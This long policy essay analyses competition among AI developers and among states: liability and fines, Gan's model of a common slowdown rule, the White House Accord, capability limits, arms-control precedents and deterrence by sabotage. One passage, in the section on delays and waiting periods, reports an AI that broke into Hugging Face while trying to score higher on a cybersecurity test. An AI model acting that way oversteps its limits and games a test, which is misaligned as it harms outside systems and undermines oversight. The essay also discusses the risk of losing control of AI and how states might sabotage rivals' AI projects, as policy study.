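If its rival is careful, a developer can expect 47.5 − 0.05*L* by being careful and 70.4 − 0.12*L* by going fast, where *L* is the loss. Being careful is better when 0.07*L* is more than 22.9, which means *L* must be above about 327. If its rival goes fast, the developer can expect 17.6 − 0.12*L* by being careful and 40 − 0.20*L* by going fast, so being careful is better when *L* is above 280. The loss must therefore rise from 50 to about 327 before a developer does better by being careful whatever its rival does. At 300, a developer would be careful if its rival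 went fast but would go fast if its rival were careful, and each would do best if it alone went fast.

Damages can be smaller if the law makes only careless developers pay them, because a developer can then avoid them by being careful. Adding 162 to the original 50 is enough in that case. But after a disaster, a court would have to work out who had been careful, possibly from records that the careless developer kept.

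The sum of 327 is more than three times the prize, and a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose each developer is worth 150. However high the damages, a disaster can cost it no more than 150. Against a careful rival, it can then expect 52.4 by going fast and 40 by being careful, so it goes fast. Raising the damages further won't change such a company's choice, though it may still influence a much richer one. Liability could also push dangerous work towards small companies with little to lose.

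Compulsory insurance is a partial answer, since the company pays before the disaster. If the law adds 277 to the loss and both developers are careful, an insurer expects to pay out 5% of that for each, or about 14. If one goes fast, the insurer expects to pay out 12% for that developer, or about 33. Charging the fast developer 19 more cancels what it would gain by going fast. This only works if the insurer knows how carefully each company works. If it charges every company the same, insurance makes matters worse, because a careless company no longer pays for its own disasters. Insurers can also go bankrupt, and no court will award damages after a catastrophe that kills everyone.

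### Fines, prizes and inspections

Liability changes the cost of a disaster, while other policies change the cost of careless work, the prize for winning, or what competitors can see. The table shows the change that would make careful work the better choice in the same example.

| What the policy changes | Example | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a disaster to every developer | Liability regardless of fault | From 50 to about 327 |
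| Cost of a disaster to a careless developer | Liability for negligence | From 50 to about 212 |
| Cost of careless work, whether or not there is a disaster | A rule for all developers, with a fine for breaking it | A certain fine of about 20 |
| The prize | A market in which the loser keeps some customers | Winner gets 63 and loser 37, instead of 100 and 0 |
| What a rival can see | Audits, published test results | A careless developer stays hidden for less than about 44% of the race |

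The fine can be so much smaller than the damages because a developer pays it every time it works carelessly, while disasters are fairly rare. Most companies could also afford it. If inspectors catch only half of the careless developers, the fine has to double to about 40. But a regulator must define careful work in advance and then check whether developers are doing it, which takes the skills that Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought regulators lacked.

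Inspections can help even without fines, provided that they show a developer whether its rival is still being careful and the developer can respond. A developer that goes fast while its rival stays careful can expect a payoff of 64.4, but only 30 once the rival speeds up too. As a rough guide, suppose its payoff rises from 30 to 64.4 in proportion to the share of the race in which it goes unnoticed. It would then have to go unnoticed for at least 44% of the race to match the 45 it would get if both stayed careful.

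### A model of a common rule

In November 2026 the economist Gan modelled how much a common rule might achieve. In the model, three companies divide their computing power between serving customers, research that makes AI more capable, and safety research, which always gets 5%. The model covers the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. If people lose control of AI at any of the companies, the catastrophe destroys the value of all three. Otherwise, one company wins a commercial prize, and reaching the more advanced AI early improves its chances. A company a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with 33% if all three are level.

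AI becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable, but safety knowledge accumulates. A year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by about 64%. Slowing AI development gives this research more time but also prolongs exposure to each dangerous system.

Gan calculates how much a month's delay must lower the accumulated risk before a company will accept it. If all three companies slow down together, none falls behind the others, and the delay costs them only 0.25% in postponed profits. They accept it if it lowers the risk by at least that much. For a company deciding alone, the delay costs another 2.5% because it reduces the company's chance of winning the prize, which brings the total to 2.75%. One company's delay also lowers the risk by only a third as much as a delay by all three. A delay by all three would therefore have to lower the risk by three times 2.75%, or about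 8.3%, before a company deciding alone would choose to do its part. That is 33 times the reduction the companies would require if they decided together.

| | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One company adopts the common rule alone | 0.06% for that company, 35% for the others | – | 57% |
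| Common rule that may add at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| No advantage in arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

If the common rule also raised the share for safety research to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1%. One company acting alone achieves only 27% of what the rule achieves when it binds everyone. Its rivals slow down a little, because each has slightly less to gain from a head start when one competitor is almost out of the race.

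The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan took from a worked example by Lifland and colleagues. Gan also assumed that racing companies would devote half of their computing power to capability research, and then set the value of a head start so that companies in the model would choose that share. The model therefore can't show that real companies are racing this hard, or that the commercial prize is the reason. If the chance of catastrophe in a race is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule still lowers it to 3.8%. If the chance in a race is below about 12%, no value of a head start makes the model fit the assumed speed.

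Limiting research to 0.06% of computing power comes very close to halting it. The rule has to be this strict because computing power doubles every six months in the model, whatever the companies do. Cutting the share for research from 50% to 25% delays the final system by only four months. Over 69 months, computing power grows almost 3,000-fold, so even a tiny share eventually allows a lot of research. In reality, companies that could do hardly any research might buy fewer chips, and a looser limit would then cause the same delay.

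Gan's model keeps each company's research share constant throughout the race, although three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. A rule that tightened as AI became more capable might achieve similar safety at a lower cost. The model also leaves out the money that companies earn from customers during the race, and harm to anyone outside the companies.

### Publishing everything

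Open publication slows Gan's companies as much as the common rule does. If all three publish every finding about capabilities immediately, they build on the same knowledge and arrive on the same day, so none can win the prize by hurrying. A company that does more research brings forward its rivals' arrival as much as its own, and raises the danger for all of them. Each company therefore weighs earlier arrival against danger as the three would if they decided together, and it slows down without being required to.

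This seems to contradict the 2013 model, in which teams took more risks when they knew each other's capabilities. Those teams could see that a rival was close behind but couldn't use its work, whereas Gan's companies can copy everything, so none of them is behind.

In practice, companies would publish late and hold some findings back. A company that published a month late would have a month's head start, and one that kept its best ideas secret would have a reason to race again. Foreign competitors could also read the findings. The model also covers only the risk of losing control of AI, so it leaves out the risk that criminals would use published methods.

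Companies currently have good commercial reasons for secrecy. Anthropic removed from METR's published assessment most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to take out confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If only one company published, it would help its rivals and learn nothing in return, so open publication would need a rule that covers all companies.

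### Promises that depend on rivals

Some companies account for their rivals' behaviour in their safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy to separate the measures it would take alone from those it recommended for the whole industry.

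A conditional promise can discourage a rival from cutting corners, since the rival knows its advantage will not last. It also protects a careful company from being the only one to hold back. With two companies, this resembles the mutual watchfulness that makes stopping possible in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But if ten companies make such promises, the least careful one could release the other nine from theirs.

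Amodei argues that competition can also improve safety, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He reports that after a few such conversations, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He accepts that commercial pressure to cut safety is real, that his strategy works best for a leading company, and that such a company's lead also speeds up the whole field.

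This is one chief executive's account of his own company's influence, and he gives no figures. It is still plausible, because a safety practice that attracts good engineers helps a company compete. Competition for engineers would do less to encourage safeguards that applicants never hear about.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. As Gan describes it, each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they pursue the goals their developers intended) and have an internal team make sure these controls work. It should also hire an independent auditor and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results. The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

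The Accord is voluntary, has no penalties, and doesn't require companies to publish their audits or limit how fast they develop AI. At the same event, Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

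In Gan's model, the Accord does not slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before from arriving early. Its audits could lead companies to spend more on safety. If all three raised the share for safety research from 5% to 25%, which the Accord does not require, they would feel safer and raise the share for capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe would still fall from 75% to 53.6%. That is slightly lower than the 57% if one company almost stopped its own research, but far higher than the 4.1% under a common rule with the same safety spending.

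Private audits also do little to reassure competitors, because a company that can't see the results of its rivals' audits doesn't know whether they are being careful and has no more reason to be careful itself. Secrecy was already a concern with an earlier federal framework for reviewing the most advanced models. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocates of AI regulation and innovation urged Trump to publish the framework. Outsiders can't judge whether a confidential review treats all competitors alike.

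### Delays and waiting periods

Companies sometimes slow down alone. In the summer of 2026, an AI that was trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

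Anthropic went further that November without such an incident. It delayed the pretraining of its next model, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei called the delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The commenter Roger Dearnaley pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

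Lifland estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, mainly because Anthropic's other research continued, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Both men could be right, because a company can lose a good part of its lead through a delay that barely changes when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland's estimate also measures only time. If Anthropic used the six weeks to make its model much harder to steal, the delay could have been worthwhile even if it didn't postpone dangerous capabilities at all.

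Amodei has also proposed a legal waiting period, during which no company could use a much more capable new model to improve its future models. He suggested 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland expects this to delay AI that fully automates AI research by about two months, and AI that automates nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. The second delay is longer than the waiting period because each generation of models helps build the next, so the waits add up. He assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which he calls generous.

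Amodei also proposes legislation for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside each company, and powers to control the pace of development. He would let the government block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports this, but thinks disputed judgements will be unavoidable because nobody yet knows how to assess such risks well. He would rather limit the computing power that companies can use for AI research, since counting chips takes less judgement than deciding whether a new system is safe.

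Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, thinks companies should go beyond slowing down case by case. He told Fortune (2026) that the whole industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing", and that companies should use the extra time to put serious controls in place.

### Limits on capability

A limit on AI capability that binds every company requires a measure they all accept. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed one based largely on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Lower perplexity generally means a more capable model. Each company would promise not to go below a common perplexity limit until it could understand and monitor its AI well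 enough.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes that companies limit how far AI can surpass people. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

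Anthropic's chief science officer replied a few days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own figures, which companies rarely disclose. But he objected that perplexity describes a model only as it is at the end of pretraining. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, a model learns to solve scientific problems and write code by trial and error. Two models with the same perplexity can therefore have very different abilities.

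Kaplan also argued that companies could easily game the measure, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning. A company at the limit could keep its pretrained model and spend the savings on reinforcement learning, which would make its AI more dangerous without changing its perplexity. Uber's engineers faced a similar temptation when the industry judged test cars by the miles they drove without human intervention.

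A limit on computing power avoids some of this but creates its own problems of definition. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company divides its computing power, how much of its AI research is done by AI, and how well people oversee its AI agents. If other companies published the same figures, a regulator could start to enforce something like Gan's rule. But each company would then have a reason to describe capabilities research as safety research. The two are hard to separate, since work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. Inspectors would need access to the projects themselves. Using several imperfect measures would also make the rule harder to game than using one.

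### Competition law and established companies

Competition law normally stops rivals from agreeing to compete less. Gan notes that the Accord may raise this problem because its signatories will meet regularly to set standards. American authorities judge qualifying research ventures and standard-setting by weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. An agreement about safety tests is easier to defend on this basis than one about prices. An agreement to slow research is harder to judge because customers would wait longer for better products. In Gan's model, customers would get more computing power in the meantime, but the model has no prices, so it can't show whether they would gain overall.

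A law that sets the pace of development directly would avoid most of this difficulty, since the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a private agreement. But when employees of AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to support slower development, critics accused them of seeking rules that would protect their employers. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) also reports the complaint that the companies could stop the work themselves.

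That complaint overlooks the farmers' problem. Anil can sensibly support a charge on spraying while he continues to spray, because he would lose by stopping alone. But a company that only pretends to want a slowdown could say the same thing. When Anthropic proposed a way for companies to slow down together, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that he did not think the call was genuine. Anthropic's proposal required the leading companies to take part and be able to show that they had slowed, so its sincerity is hard to test until the others agree.

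Rules such as required audits could protect established companies from new competitors, whatever the established companies' motives. An audit that costs $10 million would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion and all the revenue of one that earns $10 million. Governments can exempt companies that train only small models, but this doesn't help a newcomer that wants to compete at the frontier, where the rules would matter most.

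Fewer competitors might make AI safer. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two companies, 75% with three and 81% with four. This could be an argument for letting the leading companies merge, but the two that remained could charge more and would have more political power, harms that the model leaves out. OpenAI lists preventing concentrated power among the benefits of competition. A rule that applies to every company is a better way to slow the race, because it can do so without reducing the number of companies.

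### Who should act

Experts surveyed for the Delphi study between September and November 2025 gave most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. On a scale from 1 to 5, the median rating for developers was 4 or 5 for nearly all of 24 risks, and the median for governments, regulators and standards bodies was 4 or 5 for most of them. Members of the public affected by AI scored only 2 or 3 for most risks, although the experts considered them and AI's users the most vulnerable.

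*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* explains why both groups might fail to act. Developers fall behind competitors if they slow down for safety, and the same competition tempts them to lobby for weaker regulation or offer self-regulation instead. Both groups could therefore weaken together, with neither making up for the other's failures. Saeri and colleagues, who ran the study, suggest regulation, liability, compulsory insurance and transparency as remedies. Some experts mentioned race pressures in their comments, but the study did not measure how much these pressures keep developers from acting.

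The experts also estimated the chance that competition between companies or states would lead them to release unsafe AI and cause a catastrophe within five years. Their average estimate was 16.6% if everyone carried on as before and 7% with practical, cost-effective measures. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion, so these are not estimates of human extinction.

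The fall from 16.6% to 7% is weak evidence that any particular policy works. Many of the experts volunteered because they already worked on AI risk, and few had a record of accurate forecasts. The researchers deliberately described the measures only briefly, so one expert may have imagined strict liability and another voluntary audits. They did not ask which measures would be most effective.

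## Agreements and other measures between rival states

No authority can bind every state the way a law can bind every company in a country. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought this made incentives harder to change internationally than domestically. Even if a competent international regulator existed and knew the ideal rules, it would have no legitimate power to impose them on a state that refused. Rival states can still agree on limits, threaten one another, or make themselves less vulnerable.

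### Autonomous weapons

Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of Robert Work, the former deputy defense secretary, who knew that AI in weapons could cause serious accidents but also that it reacts faster than people. He expected the United States to adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and "we are at an operational disadvantage because they're operating at machine speed".

Work's position resembles that of Rousseau's stag hunters more than that of the two farmers. Suppose two states get 10 each if neither adopts autonomous weapons and 6 each if both do. If only one adopts them, it gets 8 and the other gets 0. Each state would prefer that neither had the weapons, but it does better by adopting them if it thinks the chance that its rival has adopted them is above 25%.

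It is hard to keep suspicion below such a threshold, because a drone that needs a person's approval for each target can look exactly like one that selects targets without it, and a software update can turn one into the other.

American policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The Pentagon defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Commanders must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which they can do by deciding where and when to use a weapon that then operates alone. Senior officials must approve such weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them, though the deputy secretary can waive this review for an urgent military need. Officials have not confirmed whether the United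 States is developing any, but, like Work, they say that competitors may compel it to.

One supplier, Anthropic, tried to set a stricter limit by refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought the models too unreliable for such weapons. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes that Google, OpenAI and xAI had similar contracts with the Pentagon. If any of them accepts the work, Anthropic's refusal will do little to keep AI out of fully autonomous weapons.

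Some members of Congress want firmer rules. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate panel approved rules on autonomous weapons that summer.

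The Pentagon is preparing to use many more drones. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026 to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it should reach an initial capability by 1 October 2027. Congress must authorise a new command of this kind. Its mission is to build cheap unmanned weapons in large numbers. A person can still choose the targets of such weapons, so the plan does not show that Work's condition has been met.

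Work's forecast also leaves out a reason for autonomy other than speed. If an enemy jams the radio link between a drone and its pilot, the drone is useless unless it can act alone. A state that expects jamming might therefore adopt autonomous weapons even if no adversary had them.

### What an international norm needs

Zwetsloot and Dafoe list four conditions for a norm to work, and warn that a norm may fail even if states meet all four. The table applies the conditions to a limit on AI development and to a limit on tracking a rival's nuclear forces.

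| Condition | Limit on AI development | Limit on tracking nuclear forces |
|---|---|---|
| A shared definition of the problem | Governments agree that some AI projects endanger everyone | Governments agree that exposing a rival's weapons makes war more likely |
| Agreed lines | A cap on computing power for training | A cap on radar satellites, or no sensors where missile submarines patrol |
| Means to monitor them | Chip counts, electricity use, inspections | Satellite counts, searches for seabed sensors |
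| Credible punishment | Sanctions, loss of chip supplies, sabotage | More warheads, more launchers on the move |

States have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition, and this has held up the talks. Noah Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, finds the same disagreement in the debate over the Pentagon's own plans. For AI development, states could sign the same limit for different reasons. The United States might fear losing control of AI, while China might fear American dominance. But Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, notes that influential people in China seem more doubtful than Americans that language models will lead to superintelligence. A government that doesn't expect superintelligence has little reason to make concessions to prevent it.

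The disagreement over nuclear tracking is about interests. Acton and Panda (2026) explain in *Nuclear Weapons and the Future of American Power* that American war plans still include damage limitation. A planner who wants this option sees better satellite tracking as protection, while China and Russia see the same satellites as a threat to their ability to retaliate.

A cap on computing power would set a fairly clear limit on AI, but states would have to keep lowering it. If better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given capability each year, then after three years a cap of 100,000 chips will allow what once took 800,000. Limits on tracking weapons are difficult to define, because the radar satellites that find missile trucks also monitor ships and floods. The satellites that states use to verify arms control agreements can also help them target the weapons they count. A ban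 on sensors in submarine patrol areas would be narrower, but states would have to reveal where their submarines patrol.

A state can monitor a rival's hardware more easily than its software. A large data centre is visible from space, but an observer cannot see what its chips are computing. A state can also count its rival's satellites but not see how well the rival's software analyses the images. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that an AI system could inspect a data centre's code on site and report only whether the facility complied, without revealing any secrets, but calls this idea speculative.

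A state that discovers illegal tracking of its weapons can punish it by hiding them better or building more, which also restores the state's ability to retaliate. But breaking an AI limit might give the violator such a large advantage that punishment would come too late. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) mention severe economic sanctions as a starting point, but find few concrete proposals for enforcing a limit on AI.

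### Two treaties as precedents

Zwetsloot and Dafoe briefly mention the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and the Montreal Protocol as reasons for hope. The two treaties dealt with very different incentives.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty in 1972 to limit their defences against missiles. A defence of 200 interceptors would barely matter against an attack by 2,000 warheads, but it might stop most of the 150 that a rival had left to retaliate with after a first strike. It would therefore lower *D*, the harm that a state expects if it strikes first, and make both sides quicker to attack in a crisis. It would also give the rival a reason to build more missiles. The treaty allowed each country two sites with 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 amendment reduced this to one site.

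The treaty lasted for 30 years partly because neither side gave up much. A warhead cost far less than the interceptors needed to stop it, so a large defence would have been a poor investment. Each side could also punish cheating by adding missiles. Missile defences needed huge radars that took years to build and were visible to satellites. In 1983 American satellites detected a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that violated the treaty. The Soviet government later admitted this and agreed to dismantle the radar.

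These incentives weakened after the Cold War. American leaders wanted a defence against the few missiles that a country like North Korea might build, and they worried less about how a much poorer Russia would respond. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the six months' notice that the treaty required, and the United States left in June 2002. Russia took years to respond, but in 2018 it revealed new weapons designed to get past American defences. Acton and Panda write that the United States put lower-yield warheads on some of its submarine missiles partly in response.

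The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. CFC users got the benefit but shared the damage with everyone else. The protocol banned members from trading in these chemicals with countries outside it, so countries that stayed out lost markets and supplies. From 1990, a fund paid for poorer countries to switch to substitutes. Chemical companies with substitutes to sell stood to gain when their competitors had to stop making CFCs too.

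The Montreal Protocol is still in force, and every member of the United Nations has joined. Scientists can check compliance by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported unexpected emissions of one CFC, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell. But the problem was easier than the farmers' from the start. Countries did not expect to dominate their rivals by making more refrigerants, and American officials had estimated that cutting CFCs would benefit the United States more than it cost even if no other country did the same.

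A limit on advanced AI would resemble the ABM Treaty more closely, since each government would worry that the other could gain a military advantage by cheating. The ABM Treaty shows that bitter rivals can accept a limit on a weapon when both expect a race to be futile. It gives less reason to expect them to accept a limit on a technology if either thinks it could win the race.

### Arms control in 2026

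New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Acton and Panda wrote in July that no arms control agreements remained in force. Neither country was known to have exceeded the treaty's limits, but Acton and Panda doubted that this restraint would last, partly because each country now knows less about the other's forces.

China has no such limits either. It had over 600 nuclear warheads in 2024, about three times as many as in 2019, and the Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. The United States has about 1,800 deployed warheads and nearly 2,000 in storage, and Russia's total is probably a few hundred higher.

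A race among three countries is harder to stop than one between two, because an agreement between any two leaves both worried about the third. American planners usually assign two warheads to each missile silo they want to destroy, so China's 350 new silos could lead them to ask for 700 more warheads. Russia would probably want to match these, since they could be aimed at Russia instead.

President Trump has said he is interested in nuclear arms control with both Russia and China. Acton and Panda think a breakthrough is unlikely soon, because of international tension and bitter American politics, but they warn against too much pessimism, since openings during the Cold War often came unexpectedly. The United States has a practical reason to want limits, because it is badly placed for a long arms race. It aims to make 80 plutonium cores for warheads a year, but its only working plant has recently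 made fewer than ten.

### Nuclear measures that need less trust

Some measures can reduce the danger without a treaty that sets numerical limits. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can check the other's promise, but each has its own reasons to keep it. A government that lets software launch its missiles risks starting a war by mistake, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that an adversary might manipulate such software.

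The promise is worth much less if the human has only a few minutes to decide and relies on an AI system for the warning. Longer decision times may therefore matter more. Suppose a convincing false alarm occurs once every ten years, and leaders have a 20% chance of launching if they have five minutes to decide. If they have thirty minutes, they can wait for a second radar to show an empty sky, and the chance is 2%. Over 25 years, the chance of an accidental war is about 40% with five minutes and 5% with thirty.

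AI may make states doubt their nuclear deterrent, and Pimpale expects states with such doubts to shorten decision times and rely more on launch on warning. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a hotline between leaders is of little use if there is no time for a call. A state can give itself more time by making its weapons and command posts able to survive an attack. Rivals could also keep missile submarines away from each other's coasts, though each would have trouble checking that the other had done so.

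States could also promise not to break into each other's nuclear command networks. Such a promise would be hard to monitor because a successful intruder leaves few traces, and spies have good reasons to look inside these networks. Some of the networks also carry orders for conventional forces, and armies want to disrupt those orders in any war. Still, even the stronger state gains from restraint, because a rival that fears its order to retaliate will not get through may let junior officers launch without one.

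### Why a leader would sign

Pimpale thinks a treaty could cap satellites, interceptors or the computing power used for military research, but that a country with a large lead in AI has no incentive to sign if only the country behind stands to gain. In his view, arms control has worked only when it burdened both sides about equally.

The history of the ABM Treaty suggests a way around this. A country that is behind in AI may be able to offer concessions in an area where it is stronger. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty with an interim agreement that froze the number of their long-range missile launchers. The Americans gave up a defence that Soviet leaders feared in order to stop a rapid Soviet build-up of missiles. A similar exchange might be possible today, in which the United States limits its interceptors in space and China limits its warheads.

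The leader may also have less to lose than it thinks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being first brings a decisive advantage, meaning enough power to dominate every other state. Such an advantage might require a lead of many generations of AI, and spies can steal the leader's models or competitors can train on their outputs. A leader that races also raises its own risk of losing control of AI and gives frightened rivals a reason to attack. But these arguments would not persuade a government that expects to keep both its lead and control of its AI.

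### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum direct these arguments at the view that a country should try to build artificial general intelligence before its rivals do. People who hold this view think rival countries are in a situation like the farmers', in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. A country that races alone gets 4 and leaves its rival with 0. If neither races, each gets 3, and if both race, each gets 2.

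Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff from 2 to 1 when both states race, because a race increases several independent risks. Technical work might stop AI systems from pursuing the wrong goals, but it would not stop a government from misusing AI that obeys it, or a rival from starting a war to prevent that misuse. A race also leaves less time for safety research, since doubling the speed of development halves the time researchers have to study each generation of AI before the next replaces it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because a lead may not bring dominance.

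| | B refrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The conclusion that racing is no longer the dominant choice in this table holds only for strict dominance. If B refrains, A gets 3 either way, and if B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by refraining. Racing is still weakly dominant, since it never does worse than refraining and sometimes does better.

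Their case therefore depends on B reacting to what A does. If B is certain to race when A does, racing has an expected value of 1 for A. Refraining has a higher expected value as long as the chance that B races anyway is below two-thirds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend their numbers only to rank the outcomes, so two-thirds is not an estimate, but A still needs to know how likely B is to race if A refrains. They argue that restraint makes a rival much less likely to race and leaves room for cooperation with further benefits.

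They also wrote in 2025 that no race was yet under way, because governments were investing little in the most advanced AI and researchers still moved freely between countries. That claim looks weaker now that over a thousand employees of leading companies have described intense pressure on countries not to slow down.

Their argument is much weaker if a race has already started. David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026) models two rivals that each decide when to deploy a dangerous AI. Suppose the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 20, and there is a 20% chance of a disaster that costs each side 500. The first to deploy can expect 80 − 100 − 20, or −40. The other faces the same danger without the prize and can expect −100. Each therefore does better by 60 if it goes first. If the disaster costs 5,000 instead, the payoffs are −940 and −1,000, and the difference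 is still 60.

The size of the disaster cancels out because both sides suffer it whoever deploys. This assumes that somebody will deploy and that the danger is the same in either case. Tan contrasts his result with that of Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), who model the choice before a race begins. They find that mutual restraint can be stable if the expected harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. Fear of catastrophe may therefore help prevent a race but do little to stop one that has started. This supports Zwetsloot and Dafoe's advice to start work on norms early, in a time of relative calm.

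Tan proposes that rivals share the prize. In the example, the incentive to go first disappears if the loser is guaranteed 37.5% of the prize. But a state that dominated the world could break that promise. Delaney has trouble imagining anything a country could do beforehand that would bind it to the promise afterwards. He mentions one possibility, building AI that refuses to help overthrow foreign governments and blocks the creation of AI without this safeguard.

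### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states will not rely on promises. They expect that if a state tries to dominate others through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the situation between the great powers.

A rival could begin with spying, then secretly spoil a training run so that the finished AI performs badly. If that failed, it could openly hack a data centre's cooling or power systems and, as a last resort, fire missiles at the building. Hendrycks and colleagues think defending against all this is impractical. An underground data centre might take three to five times as long to build, cost several hundred billion dollars, and still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees.

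They prefer the threat of sabotage to a voluntary moratorium, which they expect states to break because nobody could verify it and armies want the dangerous capabilities. They also reject a single American project to build superintelligence first, since China could see it from space and would not wait for it to finish. To keep the threat of sabotage stable, they want states to make clear which actions would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify them. They model this last proposal on the ABM Treaty, which they credit with keeping each side vulnerable to the other.

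Delaney divides the argument into three steps. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that China will attack American AI projects effectively enough to delay them by at least six months. If that happens, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down instead of risking a world war. The chance that all three happen is therefore about 25%. These estimates are one researcher's judgements, but they illustrate how an argument can be unlikely to hold overall even when each step is likely.

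A major weakness is that there is no clear line to defend. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, and a state could add computing power in steps so small that none seemed worth a war. Delaney replies that vague threats can also deter. Russia does not know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, and is probably more careful as a result.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence could slow AI for a while but not stop it, because better chips and algorithms will eventually make huge data centres unnecessary. They also worry that if cyber defences improve, missiles might be the only threat left, and a state could fire them at a data centre because it wrongly believed that its rival was training a dangerous system there.

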